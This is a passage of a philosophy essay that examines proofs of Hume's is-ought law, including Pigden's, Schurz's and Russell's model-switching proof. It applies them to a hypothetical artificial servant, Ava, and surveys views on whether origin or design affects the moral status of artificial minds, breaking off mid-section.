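Weiss (2024) points out in *A relevant framework for barriers to entailment* that relevance logicians have a narrower principle resembling Hume's law. Under this principle, a conditional is invalid when its "then" clause begins with "it ought to be that" but its "if" clause doesn't contain the phrase. The principle doesn't apply to Prior's either-or statement, because that statement doesn't begin with "it ought to be that".

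Prior's trick does not help the neighbour. He can validly infer from "Ben built Ava" that either Ben built Ava or she ought to serve Ben. But to conclude that she ought to serve Ben, he would have to add that Ben did not build her, which contradicts his original premise. J. M. Shorter complained in 1961 that Prior's examples are useless to anyone deciding what to do. The law therefore seems nearly right, and several philosophers have tried to state it more carefully.

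### Words that anything could replace

Pigden noticed in *Logic and the Autonomy of Ethics* (1989) that Prior could just as well have concluded that either tea-drinking is common in England or all New Zealanders are hedgehogs. The validity of Prior's argument doesn't depend on the word "ought" in its conclusion. Pigden calls an expression vacuous in the conclusion of a valid argument if the argument stays valid when we replace the expression throughout the conclusion with any other of the same grammatical type.

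He then proves that a non-logical expression which does not appear in the premises can only be vacuous in the conclusion. The proof goes roughly like this:

1. Suppose a valid argument has "F" in its conclusion but not in its premises, and that putting "G" for "F" makes it invalid.
2. Then there is some interpretation of the words on which the premises are true and the new conclusion is false.
3. Change that interpretation so that "F" means what "G" means. The premises don't contain "F", so they stay true.
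4. The original conclusion is now false, so the original argument was not valid after all.

This means that logic alone cannot support the neighbour's position over Ava's. Suppose that "Ava has a duty to serve" followed by logic alone from what Ben built and what he wrote in his notebooks, and that none of these premises mentioned duties. Then "Ava has a duty to refuse" and "Ava has freckles" would also follow from them.

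Prior thought one of his examples escaped this kind of treatment. Undertakers are church officers, so if church officers ought to be reverent, undertakers ought to be reverent. If we replace only one "ought", the argument is no longer valid. Pigden answers that we should replace both, which keeps the argument valid. Undertakers are church officers, so if church officers are hedgehogs, undertakers are hedgehogs. Similarly, the neighbour can infer from "Ava is a servant" that if all servants have a duty to clean, so does Ava. He could equally infer that if all servants have a duty to go on strike, so does Ava.

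Pigden's theorem covers only non-logical expressions, and many logicians treat "ought" as a logical word, like "not". A usual principle of deontic logic, the logic of "ought" and "may", is that whatever ought to happen may happen. If this is a truth of logic, it follows from any premise, including a purely factual one, but the inference becomes invalid if we replace "may happen" with "is impossible".

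Pigden replies that deontic logic is not really logic. Many deontic logicians consider it a logical truth that nobody ought to do the impossible. Martin Luther believed that God foreknows everything by necessity, which Pigden takes to imply that every human act is necessary. Luther also believed that God forbids some of these acts, so on his view people ought to avoid things they cannot avoid. Pigden claims only that Luther did not contradict himself, not that his view is sensible. That seems right, but a proof of Hume's law would be more secure if it didn't depend on rejecting deontic logic.

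Gerhard Schurz gave a proof of Hume's law in *The Is-Ought Problem* (1997). He treats "ought" as a logical word, so he keeps it fixed and replaces whatever it applies to. He proves that if "ought" appears in the conclusion of a valid argument but not in the premises, we can replace what follows it with anything and the argument will still be valid. In Prior's example, the premise that tea-drinking is common in England would equally imply that either tea-drinking is common in England or all New Zealanders ought to be given medals. However, Schurz has to start with a list of moral words. Gillian Russell considers this unfortunate, because people who argue about Hume's law often disagree about which words are moral.

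### Switching the ideal worlds

Russell's own proof, which she gave in an article of 2022 and developed in her book *Barriers to Entailment* (2023), needs no list of moral words. She asks instead whether a change in moral standards could make a sentence false. To make this precise, she uses models. A model consists of:

- a set of possible worlds, which are ways things could be;
- one of these worlds, which we treat as the actual one;
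- a non-empty set of the worlds, which we treat as ideal (Russell's word is "superb");
- a specification of which basic sentences, such as "Ava cleans the kitchen", are true in each world.

"Ava ought to clean" is true in a model if she cleans in every ideal world, and "Ava may clean" is true if she cleans in at least one. "Necessarily, Ava cleans" is true if she cleans in every possible world, ideal or not. A set of premises entails a conclusion if the conclusion is true in every model where all the premises are true.

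A switch of a model (Russell calls it an "S-shift") has the same worlds, actual world and basic facts, but may have a different set of ideal worlds. A sentence is normative if it is true in some model and false in some switch of that model. Otherwise it is descriptive. "Tea-drinking is common in England" is descriptive, because its truth does not depend on which worlds are ideal. "All New Zealanders ought to be shot" is normative, because it becomes false if we switch to ideal worlds that contain unharmed New Zealanders. A set of premises is normative if all of them are true in some model and at least one is false in some switch of that model.

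Restall and Russell's earlier proof, in *Barriers to Consequence* (2010), used a stricter test. A sentence counted as normative only if, for every model in which it was true, switching the ideal worlds or adding new worlds could make it false. Vranas (2010) raised two problems in *Comments on Greg Restall & Gillian Russell's "Barriers to Implication"*.

His main objection was that their law left out sentences like "every citizen ought to vote". This is plainly a moral sentence, but it failed the strict test because it is trivially true if there are no citizens, and changing the ideal worlds won't then make it false. The neighbour's premise 2a, that a being built to serve has no right to refuse, has the same form, so the 2010 law would not have ruled out deriving it from descriptive premises.

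Vranas's more technical objection was that in these models "necessarily, A" entails "it ought to be that A", although the premise has nothing to do with morality. The entailment holds because whatever is true in every possible world is also true in every ideal world. Restall and Russell's proof didn't cover such cases because it was for a language with no word for "necessarily".

The inference from what must be so to what ought to be so works only for what could not have been otherwise, such as two and two making four. Some deontic logicians reject it even in those cases, since it is odd to say that two and two ought to make four. If Ben builds Ava so that she cannot refuse, the inference does not show that she ought to serve, because he could have built her differently and there are therefore possible worlds in which she refuses.

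Russell's later proof deals with both objections. A sentence now counts as normative if a switch makes it false in at least one model, so "every citizen ought to vote" is normative. To deal with necessity, she adds an exception to the law.

Russell found the right exception to Hume's law by thinking about the word "I". The philosopher David Lewis imagined two gods, one on the tallest mountain and one on the coldest. In Russell's version, each god knows every truth he can state without words like "I" and "here". He knows that one god throws thunderbolts, but he can't deduce "I throw thunderbolts", because that is true of one god and false of the other. But if he knows that all gods live on mountains, he can deduce "if I am a god, I live on a mountain", because this is true whichever god he is. In the same way, a descriptive premise can entail a normative conclusion if it makes the conclusion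 true whichever worlds are ideal.

Here is Russell's theorem, where Γ is any set of sentences and φ is any sentence:

**If Γ is descriptive and φ is normative, then Γ does not entail φ, unless φ is true in every switch of every model of Γ.**

A model of Γ is a model in which all the sentences in Γ are true. The proof is short:

1. Suppose the "unless" clause does not hold. Then some model of Γ has a switch in which φ is false.
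2. Γ is descriptive, so all its sentences are still true in that switch.
3. The switch is therefore a model in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false.
4. Therefore, Γ does not entail φ.

Neither of Prior's arguments is a counterexample to the theorem. If tea-drinking is common in England, the either-or statement is true whichever worlds are ideal, so the argument for it falls under the "unless" clause. The premises of the argument for shooting New Zealanders are normative as a set, because if tea-drinking is not common, the either-or statement depends entirely on what ought to happen to New Zealanders, and a switch can make it false.

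It also handles an example George Mavrodes published in 1964. If people ought to do something only when they can do it, then "Ava cannot be in two rooms at once" implies that it is not the case that she ought to be. No possible world has Ava in two rooms at once, so no ideal world does, whichever worlds are ideal.

### Ava in two models

To test the neighbour's argument, suppose there are three possible worlds, and Ben builds Ava to serve him in all of them. In the cleaning world, she cleans the kitchen. In the refusal world, which is the actual one, she refuses and Ben leaves her alone. In the force world, she refuses and Ben drags her to the sink.

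The neighbour thinks that only the cleaning world is ideal. His daughter thinks that the refusal world is ideal too.

| | Neighbour's model | Daughter's model |
|---|---|---|
| Ben built Ava | True | True |
| Ben built Ava to serve him | True | True |
| Ava refuses to clean | True | True |
| Ideal worlds | Cleaning | Cleaning and refusal |
| Ava ought to clean | True | False |
| Ava may refuse | False | True |

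The daughter's model is a switch of the neighbour's. It makes both of his premises true and his conclusion, that Ava may not refuse, false. So his premises don't entail his conclusion, and he cannot rely on the "unless" clause.

More facts of the same kind would not change this. The neighbour could quote every page of Ben's notebooks and every receipt for Ava's parts, and all of it would still be true in his daughter's model. In both models, Ben gets what he wanted only in the cleaning world. We can learn from Ben's purpose which world that is, but not whether the other worlds are less than ideal.

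The neighbour may also mean that Ben does no wrong if he forces Ava. This doesn't follow either, since "Ben may force Ava" is false in both models. It doesn't even follow from "Ava ought to clean", which is true in the neighbour's own model. "Ben may force Ava" would be true only if we counted the force world as ideal. The models don't represent to whom a duty is owed, so they can show whether Ben ought to leave Ava alone, but not whether he owes it to her.

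The argument becomes valid if we add premise 2a, "if someone builds a being to serve him, that being may not refuse to serve him". But 2a is true in the neighbour's model and false in his daughter's, so his premises are no longer descriptive as a set, and Hume's law doesn't apply to them. Putting "necessarily" in front of 2a makes no difference, since the same switch still makes it false. Searle's argument about promising also needs a rule that a switch can make false. MacIntyre's argument that a sea captain ought to do whatever a sea captain ought to do falls under the "unless" clause.

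### One premise at a time, or all together

Hume's law is about arguments with no moral premises, which can mean either that no single premise is moral or that the premises taken together are not moral. Brown argues in *Two Versions of Hume's Law* (2015) that the law is false on the first reading and true on the second.

If we take the premises one at a time, Prior's dilemma refutes Hume's law, unless there are no moral sentences at all, in which case the law is trivial. Brown shows why it helps to take the premises together by comparing moral sentences with offensive ones. "You are either a genius or an idiot" is not offensive, and neither is "you are no genius", but someone who says both has called you an idiot. Similarly, neither premise of the argument for shooting New Zealanders has to be moral by itself, as long as together they imply something moral.

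Brown holds that a conjunction can have more content than its parts but never less, so if one part is moral, the whole is moral too. He raises an apparent counterexample himself. "All Australians are morally depraved" seems moral, but its conjunction with "no Australians are morally depraved" is equivalent to "there are no Australians", which is clearly not moral. Brown concludes that "all Australians are morally depraved" isn't moral after all, and only seems so because nobody would normally say it without believing that some Australians exist and are depraved.

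By the same reasoning, 2a would not be moral either. Together, "every being built to serve has a duty to serve" and "no being built to serve has a duty to serve" entail only that nobody has built a being to serve. On Brown's view, the neighbour's premises would become moral only when he adds that Ben built Ava to serve him.

This is hard to believe, because Ava's defender could reject 2a as a monstrous principle before anyone had built anything. Russell's definition fits this better, since it counts 2a as normative. But Russell has to accept that "nobody has ever built a being to serve him" entails 2a. The entailment holds only because 2a would then apply to nobody, and the same premise also entails that every being built to serve has a duty to refuse. The "unless" clause covers both entailments, and neither bears on what Ava should do, since Ben has built her.

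Humberstone discusses a rival proposal, made by Toomas Karmo in 1988, on which whether a sentence is moral depends partly on the facts. Prior's either-or statement is not moral in a world where tea-drinking is common in England, because it is true there whatever the moral standard is, but it is moral in a world where tea-drinking is rare, because its truth there depends on the standard. Karmo can then prove that no sound argument (a valid one with true premises) goes from non-moral premises to a moral conclusion. If the premises are true whatever the standard is, so is any conclusion that follows from them, and that conclusion is therefore not moral.

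Russell objects to Karmo's definition of "moral" because whether a sentence is moral should depend on what it says, not on how much tea people drink. The objection is fair, but the neighbour wants to show that Ava, who exists, has a duty, and an argument with a false premise can't show that. Karmo's simple result is enough for the neighbour's case, and it needs no "unless" clause.

### Whether the proof assumes its result

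A satirical blog post describes Russell's article as thirty pages spent proving a definition. The article defines descriptive sentences as those that no switch can make false, and normative sentences as those that some switch can, so it seems unsurprising that descriptive sentences do not entail normative ones.

Russell replies in her book to critics who call the theorem trivial. According to Humberstone, she says the theorem's being easy to grasp counts in its favour, because Hume's law was never meant only for experts. This is a good answer to someone who finds the proof too easy, but a weaker one to someone who thinks that allowing the exception amounts to giving up the law.

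This second complaint is largely correct. A switch may leave the ideal worlds unchanged, so every model counts as a switch of itself. If the "unless" clause holds, then φ is true in every model of Γ, so Γ entails φ. Conversely, descriptive premises remain true in every switch, so if they entail φ, then φ is also true in every switch and the clause holds. The exception therefore covers every case in which descriptive premises entail a normative conclusion. We can't conclude from the theorem alone that any particular argument is invalid. To show that the neighbour's argument is invalid, we had to find his daughter's model.

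The theorem still shows what a successful argument would have to look like. If descriptive premises entail a conclusion about what ought to happen, that conclusion is true whichever worlds are ideal. It therefore can't settle a dispute between people who accept the same facts but disagree about which worlds are ideal. The neighbour wanted to settle this kind of dispute with his daughter.

He could object that the models are biased against him, since they let the ideal worlds vary while the facts about making and purpose stay the same. If being built to serve creates a duty, he might say, we should reject his daughter's model as illegitimate. If we allow only models in which 2a is true, "Ben built Ava to serve him" does entail "Ava may not refuse". Russell's theorem still holds, because the inference now falls under the "unless" clause.

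So we can't use the theorem to decide which models to allow. But Pigden had considered such restrictions in 1989. He points out that a postulate used to exclude models has the same effect as an extra premise, and that it is clearer to call it one. This seems right. Logic is supposed to apply to every subject, and 2a applies only to makers and the beings they make. The neighbour doesn't give his daughter any new reason to believe 2a by calling it a rule of logic.

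### Hume's law without the fact-value distinction

In a November review of *Barriers to Entailment*, Pigden (2025) says that Russell's proof of Hume's law gives no support to a strong version of the fact-value distinction, on which moral claims are not factual or are neither true nor false.

His reason is that Russell proves similar results about subjects that have nothing to do with value. For example, Burgess and Maclean, two of the Cambridge graduates who spied for the Soviet Union, fled to Russia, but it doesn't follow that all the Cambridge spies did. We can add Anthony Blunt, who stayed in Britain, and it will still be true that the other two fled. In general, adding more individuals can falsify a statement about all of them but not a statement about particular ones. Russell also shows that premises about the past and present don't entail conclusions about the future, with similar exceptions,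 because we can change the future without changing the past.

As with hedgehogs, nobody infers from these gaps that statements about all spies, or about next week, are not factual. Some philosophers do deny that there are already truths about the future, but for other reasons. The gap between "is" and "ought" likewise does not show that "ought" statements are not factual.

In 1989, Pigden suggested why so many philosophers had thought otherwise. In the mid-twentieth century, many of them were verificationists, who held that the meaning of a factual statement ties it to the observations that would verify it. On that view, "there is a hedgehog in front of me" follows from statements about what I see and feel. Only moral statements would then have a gap between them and the evidence, and this would need a special explanation. Hare explained it by saying that moral judgements differ in kind from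 descriptions. In an early article, Philippa Foot denied that there was a gap in order to avoid this conclusion. Pigden thinks they both made the same mistake, because once we give up verificationism, factual statements also have a gap between them and the evidence.

Russell's proof also doesn't presuppose the fact-value distinction. In each of her models, "Ava ought to clean" is true or false, just as "Ava is in the kitchen" is. Someone who thinks it is a plain fact that Ben was cruel to Ava can therefore accept every step. A philosopher who thinks that moral judgements are disguised commands can accept Hume's law too, but would have to explain what "true in a model" means for a command.

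### Necessary ties between origin and rights

Some philosophers have worried that supervenience, the thesis that there can be no moral difference without a non-moral one, threatens Hume's law. If the thesis is true, the non-moral facts about a person seem to fix the moral facts about her, so a complete description of the non-moral facts would apparently entail what she ought to do.

Pigden answers in his review that this confuses two kinds of necessity. Suppose it is necessary that any being exactly like Ava in its history and make-up has a duty to serve. The statement "if a being is like this, it has a duty to serve" is then a necessary truth but, like "water is H2O", not a truth of logic. An argument from Ava's history to her duty would still need this normative statement as a premise.

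The two models contain the same facts and different duties, but they don't violate supervenience, because they represent two rival moral views about one Ava rather than two identical Avas with different duties. The neighbour can hold that every being exactly like Ava has a duty to serve, and his daughter can hold that none has, without either of them treating like cases differently. At most one of them is right, and if moral truths of this kind are necessary, the other believes something that could not have been true. We can't determine which by logic alone.

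So the neighbour could be right even if Hume's law is true. The law is also compatible with the theist's premise 2c, that a perfectly good being has authority over whatever it creates out of nothing, even if 2c is true in every possible world. Hume's law concerns only what follows without a moral premise, so it doesn't support the view that origins never matter morally.

Hume's law also applies to considerations that nearly everyone accepts as morally relevant. Suppose Ben is burning Ava's hand, she is in agony, and he has nothing to gain by it. It doesn't follow by logic alone that he ought to stop, because we can describe a model in which all these facts are true and he carries on in some of the ideal worlds. Nobody would conclude from this that Ava's pain is morally irrelevant, and we would think that anyone who believed in such a model had terrible moral views.

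So if the critic rejects the neighbour's argument only because it goes from "is" to "ought", he has to reject the argument from Ava's pain as well. He could instead add a moral premise about pain and deny 2a, but he would then have to explain why pain matters and Ben's purpose doesn't. He might say that pain is bad for Ava whatever anyone intended when they built her, whereas Ben's purpose is only something that Ben wanted. This is a good reason to reject 2a, but it is a moral one, so the neighbour can dispute it without making a logical mistake.

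## Engineered children and artificial minds, 2001–2026

Logic alone can't show whether a being built to serve has a right to refuse, so the neighbour and his critics both need moral reasons. The philosopher Kurt Baier had offered the critics one in *The Meaning of Life*, a 1957 lecture. He distinguished the purposes people have when they act, such as buying bread, from the purposes things have because somebody made them for a use. He thought it insulting to say a person has a purpose in the way a corkscrew does. A guest at a garden party who asks a man in livery "What are you for?" treats him as a gadget.

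Baier was objecting to the belief that God made people for a purpose. Epoché Magazine's *Is it Morally Permissible to Create AI Androids Merely to Serve us?* (2024) doubts that the objection works against God, but applies it to people who might one day build conscious androids. The essay combines the objection with Kant's principle that we must never treat a person merely as a means, and argues that creating a person only to serve oneself violates this principle and is therefore wrong.

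A remark can be both insulting and true, so Baier hasn't shown that Ava has no purpose, and Ben's notebooks show that he had one for her. Baier says the insult lies in suggesting that a person's own wishes and aims "are to count for little or nothing". But "Ben built Ava to clean" doesn't imply that her aims count for nothing, unless we add something like 2a, the premise that a being built to serve has no right to refuse. Baier reminds us how unattractive that premise is, but this won't persuade someone who already accepts it for Ava.

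### Children whose parents chose their genes

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas raised a related worry about human beings in *The Future of Human Nature* (2001). Suppose a couple choose genes that will give their daughter a talent for the violin, and she grows up wanting to be a vet. Habermas thinks their choice could damage her view of herself in two ways. She may not feel like the sole author of her own life, because someone else's plan is part of her body. She may also not feel equal to her parents, because they designed her and she can never do the same to them.

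Parents also shape their children by bringing them up, often with plans just as definite. Habermas replies that a child can argue with her parents and later reject what they taught her, but she can't reject genes they chose for her. He makes an exception for preventing serious disease, because we can presume the child would agree.

Critics can point out that nobody chooses her own genes. A girl who gets her musical talent by chance can't argue with it any more than a girl whose parents selected it, and neither has to play the violin. Habermas answers that chance has no intentions, so the first girl has no designer whose expectations she must live with. That difference is real, but its importance depends on what the parents do. A daughter whose parents chose her genes and then let her train as a vet may feel freer than one whose parents left her genes alone but forced her to practise the violin.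 Ordinary parents also decide whether their child will exist, which she can never decide for them.

Habermas argues that the parents wrong their daughter by designing her, because this makes it harder for her to see herself as free and equal. He doesn't claim that she has fewer rights than other people. His complaint would make little sense if she did, because he assumes that she is free and equal. A woman whose parents taught her that she was inferior could make the same complaint. So even if Ava can't see herself as Ben's equal, the neighbour can't infer that she isn't.

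### Whether status depends on origin

Also in 2001, the philosopher Nick Bostrom stated in *Ethical Principles in the Creation of Artificial Minds* that how a being came to exist does not affect its moral status, and that deliberate design does not reduce it. In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Bostrom and Yudkowsky give a more careful version, the Principle of Ontogeny Non-Discrimination ("ontogeny" here means how a being came to exist). Under this principle, if two beings function alike and have the same conscious experience, how each came to exist makes no difference to their moral status.

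Under the careful version, origin can affect moral status indirectly. Bostrom and Yudkowsky imagine a procedure during pregnancy that causes a fetus to develop without a brain. The procedure affects the child's moral status only because it leaves the child without a mind, so a child who lacks a brain from natural causes has the same status.

Bostrom and Yudkowsky support the principle with human cases. People once widely believed that bloodline or caste determined a person's status, but few now defend this. Parents who use in vitro fertilisation, or select sperm and eggs, introduce some choice and design into their children's conception, and we don't think less of the children. Even people who oppose human cloning generally accept that a cloned baby would have the same status as any other baby. They extend this reasoning to wholly artificial minds.

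The neighbour can accept all these cases and still deny that they extend to Ava, on the grounds that clones and babies conceived in a laboratory are human beings with human genes and she isn't. He would be right that the human cases don't entail anything about her. But he has to explain why being designed would count against having rights once the materials are no longer biological. Bostrom and Yudkowsky defend a separate principle that what a being is made of does not matter in itself, and they compare material to skin colour.

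The principle about origin is more plausible than 2a, but it is still a moral premise, like the critic's earlier claim that Ava's rights depend only on what she is like now.

Schwitzgebel and Garza try to assume less. Their main argument is:

1. If one being deserves more moral consideration than another, some relevant difference between them must explain this.
2. There could be artificial minds that do not differ from human beings in any relevant respect.
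3. Therefore, there could be artificial minds that deserve a similar degree of moral consideration to human beings.

Step 1 resembles supervenience but is stronger, because it requires a difference that matters, not just any difference. The argument is valid, and people who disagree about what matters can all accept it. A utilitarian may think the capacity for pleasure and pain is what matters, and a Kantian may think it is the capacity to reason. The conclusion is only that such minds are possible, so it implies nothing about any existing machine.

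The neighbour will reject step 2, because every artificial mind differs from human beings in origin. Schwitzgebel and Garza answer that only psychological and social properties bear directly on moral status. They support this partly by imagining a surgeon who replaces a small part of a woman's brain with an artificial part that does the same job. The woman keeps her rights. The surgeon could in principle repeat this until nothing natural was left, and the woman would still have her rights.

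That argument works better against prejudice about materials than against prejudice about origins. The woman was once a baby with human parents, and replacing her brain doesn't change her past. The neighbour can therefore say that the woman keeps her rights because of her origin.

In another, more useful case, they imagine a society in which some people were constructed as infants from raw materials, without any human ancestors. These people grow up among the rest, think and feel as the rest do, and don't know that they are different. Schwitzgebel and Garza say that it would be a "cruel moral mistake" to demote them when the truth came out. I find this convincing, because a man who learned that his wife of twenty years had begun this way could not infer that he had ever had the right to sell her.

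Schwitzgebel and Garza's general theory still has a gap. They count social relationships among the properties that can affect status, and being someone's creation looks like a social relationship, so the neighbour could say that it lowers Ava's status. To answer him, they need the further judgement that owing one's existence to a maker is not a relevant difference. They draw this judgement from the case of the constructed infants.

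### The debt of existence

The neighbour might now argue that Ava owes Ben a debt. Schwitzgebel and Garza imagine a robot with a mind like ours that costs $1,000 to build and $10 a month to maintain. After two years its owner decides he would rather spend the $10 on a magazine subscription. When the robot objects to dying for the sake of a magazine, he calls it ungrateful. It owes him its life, he says, and should be thankful for the time it has had.

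A defender of the owner could compare the robot to a steer on a well-run farm. The steer has a pleasant life on green hills, and it would never have existed if the rancher hadn't planned to kill it for meat. Its life as a whole, including the early death, is good, so perhaps it has nothing to complain about. Schwitzgebel and Garza are unsure whether this argument works for steers, but they reject it for beings like us. They imagine a couple, Ana and Vijay, who have a son and give him eight happy years. On his ninth birthday, they decide they would rather have a boat than keep paying for him. They can't easily find anyone else to take him, so they kill him painlessly. They explain that they would never have had him if they had expected to pay for him until he was eighteen.

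Ana and Vijay have plainly done something terrible, and their excuse has the same form as the robot owner's. So a maker does not gain the right to end a happy life just because that life depends on the maker's plans.

The excuse fails because people usually get into debt by accepting a loan, and Ava couldn't accept or refuse anything before she existed. If Ben's act was a gift, he can't demand anything in return. The neighbour may answer that Ava's service was a condition of her existence. That is true in the sense that Ben wouldn't have built her without expecting her to serve, but his expectation doesn't oblige her to serve. A man may have become a plumber only because he expected to get rich, but nobody owes him riches. A condition can also be a term that binds someone because she agreed to it, but Ava agreed to nothing.

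Contrary to the objection, Schwitzgebel and Garza think that making a being with a mind like ours adds to the maker's duties towards it. They compare these duties with those of an employer, a parent and a god. An employer's duties are usually too weak. A parent's duties fit better when the new being needs support and its maker shapes its character. When the maker completely controls the being's mind and surroundings, as with conscious characters in a computer simulation, they think the maker has the duties of a god, including a duty to prevent needless suffering.

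Bostrom also combines equal status with special duties. Two of his other principles are that people who create new beings must provide for them fairly, and that creators share responsibility for what those beings do, to the extent that they controlled what sort of beings they made.

So Schwitzgebel and Garza also argue from origin, and they too need a bridge premise, roughly that anyone who knowingly brings a being with needs into existence owes it care. This premise holds up well in other cases. A driver who takes a hitchhiker deep into the desert may not leave him there, even though the driver had no duty to pick him up. The driver has made the hitchhiker need his help, as Ben has done to Ava. Nothing comparable supports 2a. A driver doesn't acquire a right to the hitchhiker's labour by offering him a lift, even if he stopped only because he wanted help with his luggage.

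### Design as evidence about a mind

All this assumes that Ava can think and feel. In a real case we would have to find out, and her behaviour would be our most obvious evidence. In *Welcoming Robots into the Moral Circle* (2020), Danaher argues that behaviour is sufficient evidence. If a robot consistently behaves like a being we agree has moral status, he says, we should grant it the same status. He allows that consciousness may be what ultimately matters, but we can't observe anyone's consciousness directly, so we have to rely on what we can observe.

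Danaher considers two objections that correspond to origin arguments and purpose arguments. He uses Aristotle's terms "efficient cause" for what brought a thing into existence and "final cause" for the end it serves.

The objection about efficient causes is that people program and manufacture robots, whereas animals evolve and grow. Danaher replies that the difference is smaller than it looks. Breeders design animals, and genetic engineers may soon design children. We would not give those children a lower status because someone designed them. Some engineers also copy evolution by letting programs vary and selecting the best, and he finds it implausible that a machine would gain moral status just because its makers used this method.

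The objection about final causes is that someone will have designed the robot to serve people. Danaher answers that on an evolutionary view, natural selection designed humans to survive and reproduce, and that on many religious views, God designed them to worship him. Neither belief leads people to deny that humans have moral status. A critic may also object that somebody will own the robot. But people own animals that the law protects from cruelty, and they once owned other people. Danaher thinks that in both cases the moral status of the owned being is a reason to question the ownership.

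These replies succeed against anyone who thinks design takes away moral status. But Michael Hauskeller had made a different point in 2017 when discussing whether a robot could love someone. He argued that as long as we can explain the robot's behaviour by saying that someone programmed it to behave that way, we have no good reason to think the behaviour expresses anything more.

Smids (2020), in *Danaher’s Ethical Behaviourism*, develops this into an argument about explanation. When someone kicks a dog and it yelps and shrinks away, we infer that it feels pain, because pain best explains the yelping. Now imagine a robot dog that behaves in the same way. We can explain its behaviour in two ways:

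- It yelps because it feels pain.
- It yelps because its designers made it simulate a dog in pain.

Smids thinks simulation is a much better explanation. Nobody knows how to build a robot dog that feels pain, and trying to do so would complicate the design without improving the toy. The robot also has none of the nerves that produce pain in dogs and in us. So its yelp is poor evidence that it feels pain, even though the same yelp from a dog would be good evidence.

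Danaher answered the view that nothing designed can have moral status, but Smids points out that Hauskeller doesn't hold that view and allows that somebody might one day build a robot that is a real person. The question is whether a robot's behaviour gives us reason to think it has a mind.

The two explanations don't exclude each other, because a designer might produce the yelp by producing pain. Natural selection also explains a real dog's yelp, in a sense, since dogs yelp partly because yelping helped their ancestors. We still think dogs feel pain, because we think selection worked by giving them pain. Knowing that something was designed therefore doesn't settle much by itself, and we have to know how the design works. Smids accepts that a machine might have to be self-aware to behave exactly as if it were, although he doubts it.

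*Can We Have Moral Status for Robots on the Cheap?* (Köhler 2023) gives a further reason to doubt that behaviour is enough for moral status. Köhler borrows a thought experiment about a robot that contains a list of everything a particular woman might ever encounter and how she would respond. The robot behaves just like her by looking up each response. If a boulder were about to crush one of them, we should save the woman without hesitation. Danaher could reply that he counts the workings of the brain as behaviour, and that nothing in the robot works like her brain. Köhler argues that Danaher's test would then be plausible only because it matches a particular theory of what minds are. Our judgements about which beings matter follow our judgements about which have minds.

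Origin can therefore play three different roles in an argument about Ava:

- **Fixing her status.** Ben built her, so she matters less.
- **Creating special duties.** Ben built her, so he owes her care that a stranger doesn't.
- **Serving as evidence.** Ben built her to imitate feelings, so her tears may not show that she has any.

People can accept design as evidence about a being and still deny that it lowers the being's status, as Smids does. The argument from evidence is a factual inference from how Ben built Ava to what goes on inside her. It becomes a moral argument only when someone adds the premise that beings without feelings have no claim to our concern.

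If Ava's origin matters only as evidence about her mind, it stops mattering once we have better evidence. Suppose we learn for certain that she is in pain when Ben burns her hand. The notebook in which he planned to make her wince convincingly then gives us no reason to doubt her pain. But if her origin directly lowered her status, it would still matter however much we learned about her mind. The neighbour accepts that Ava can feel pain and says that she must serve anyway, so he can't use Hauskeller's point.

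### What we should build

Joanna Bryson openly states that it is right for people to own robots. Her main question in *Patiency Is Not a Virtue* (2016) is about design, and she argues that we should not build artificial moral patients, meaning artificial beings with moral status. When we ask what we owe to natural beings, she says, we have to take them as they are. With artefacts, we can also choose what they will be like, so we can build machines to which we would owe nothing.

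Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. We can build useful machines that do not suffer, fear death or long for higher status.
2. Machines that we had duties towards would compete with people for resources, and their makers could use them to avoid responsibility for what the machines did.
3. A machine that we never build loses nothing.
4. Therefore, we should not build machines that we would have duties towards.

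This is a serious proposal, and it relies on neither a maker's right nor a purpose argument. It also gives some weight to the machine's interests, since Bryson thinks it would be wrong to make a machine that fears injury or humiliation. But accepting it would not support the neighbour's case about Ava. Even if Ben should not have built a being who minds cleaning, it doesn't follow that he may make her clean. Similarly, people who think a couple should not have had a child still expect them to feed it.

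Step 1 is the most doubtful. Bryson says we can remain agnostic about whether machines have conscious experiences, because we can avoid giving them motives that involve suffering. She adds that we know we can do this because we already have. But someone who was agnostic would not be sure that existing machines don't suffer.

Bryson also says that the place of machines in society calls for normative reasoning, because "is is not ought". She avoids deriving values from facts by openly assuming that a moral system should be coherent and should change existing norms as little as possible. But the second assumption would have favoured slaveholders in a society where slavery was normal. She also suggests seeing the end of legal slavery as morality changing along with society, and not simply as the correction of a mistake. If that were right, it would be hard to say what was wrong with slavery while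 most people approved of it. Someone can reject this view of morality and still accept her advice about what to build.

David Gunkel, an American philosopher of technology, uses Hume's distinction to classify the whole debate in *Robot Rights* (2018). He separates the question of whether robots can have rights from the question of whether they should. This gives four possible positions:

| | Robots should have rights | Robots should not have rights |
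|---|---|---|
| **Robots can have rights** | Machines with minds like ours would deserve rights | We could make machines with rights, but ought not to (Bryson) |
| **Robots cannot have rights** | Machines have no interests, but protecting them is good for people | Machines are tools and nothing more |

Gunkel attributes the position in the lower left corner to Kate Darling, who suggests legal protection for lifelike robots partly because people who get used to mistreating them may come to treat other people worse. On this reasoning, a law against kicking robot dogs would be meant to benefit people.

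Gunkel's table usefully shows that Bryson and someone who calls robots mere tools can agree about policy for different reasons. But his two questions do not exactly separate "is" from "ought". "Ava has a moral right to refuse" is already a normative statement. Whether a robot can have such a right depends both on what a robot can be like and on the moral question of which features give a being rights. A purely factual question would be something like whether a robot can feel pain.

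Gunkel is dissatisfied with all four positions. Drawing on the French philosopher Emmanuel Levinas, he suggests that we first encounter others and have to respond to them, and only later decide what properties they have. This describes fairly well how people come to care about their dogs. But it is risky as an account of who has rights, because people have often looked at other people and felt no need to respond. Abolitionists, for example, had to be able to tell slaveholders that they were wrong about the people they enslaved.

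### Servants who want to serve

Suppose Ben builds a second being, Eve, who loves cleaning and is miserable on her days off. The neighbour's argument seems unnecessary, because Eve never refuses to clean.

Petersen defends making such servants. He imagines a "Person-o-matic", a machine that produces an artificial person to any specification at the push of a button. He thinks making willing servants is not wrong if they enjoy their work and their desires would survive careful reflection, as Schwitzgebel and Garza (2020) explain in *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom*. Many people like washing dishes, and we don't pity them. A utilitarian can approve because the servants are happy, and someone who cares more about autonomy can approve because the servants choose their work and would choose it again after thinking it over.

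Schwitzgebel and Garza disagree, and begin with an example from a comic novel. In a futuristic restaurant, a talking cow recommends parts of its own body to the diners. When one of them, Arthur, orders a green salad, the cow is offended. Arthur's friends point out that he usually eats cows that haven't consented, so eating this one should be an improvement.

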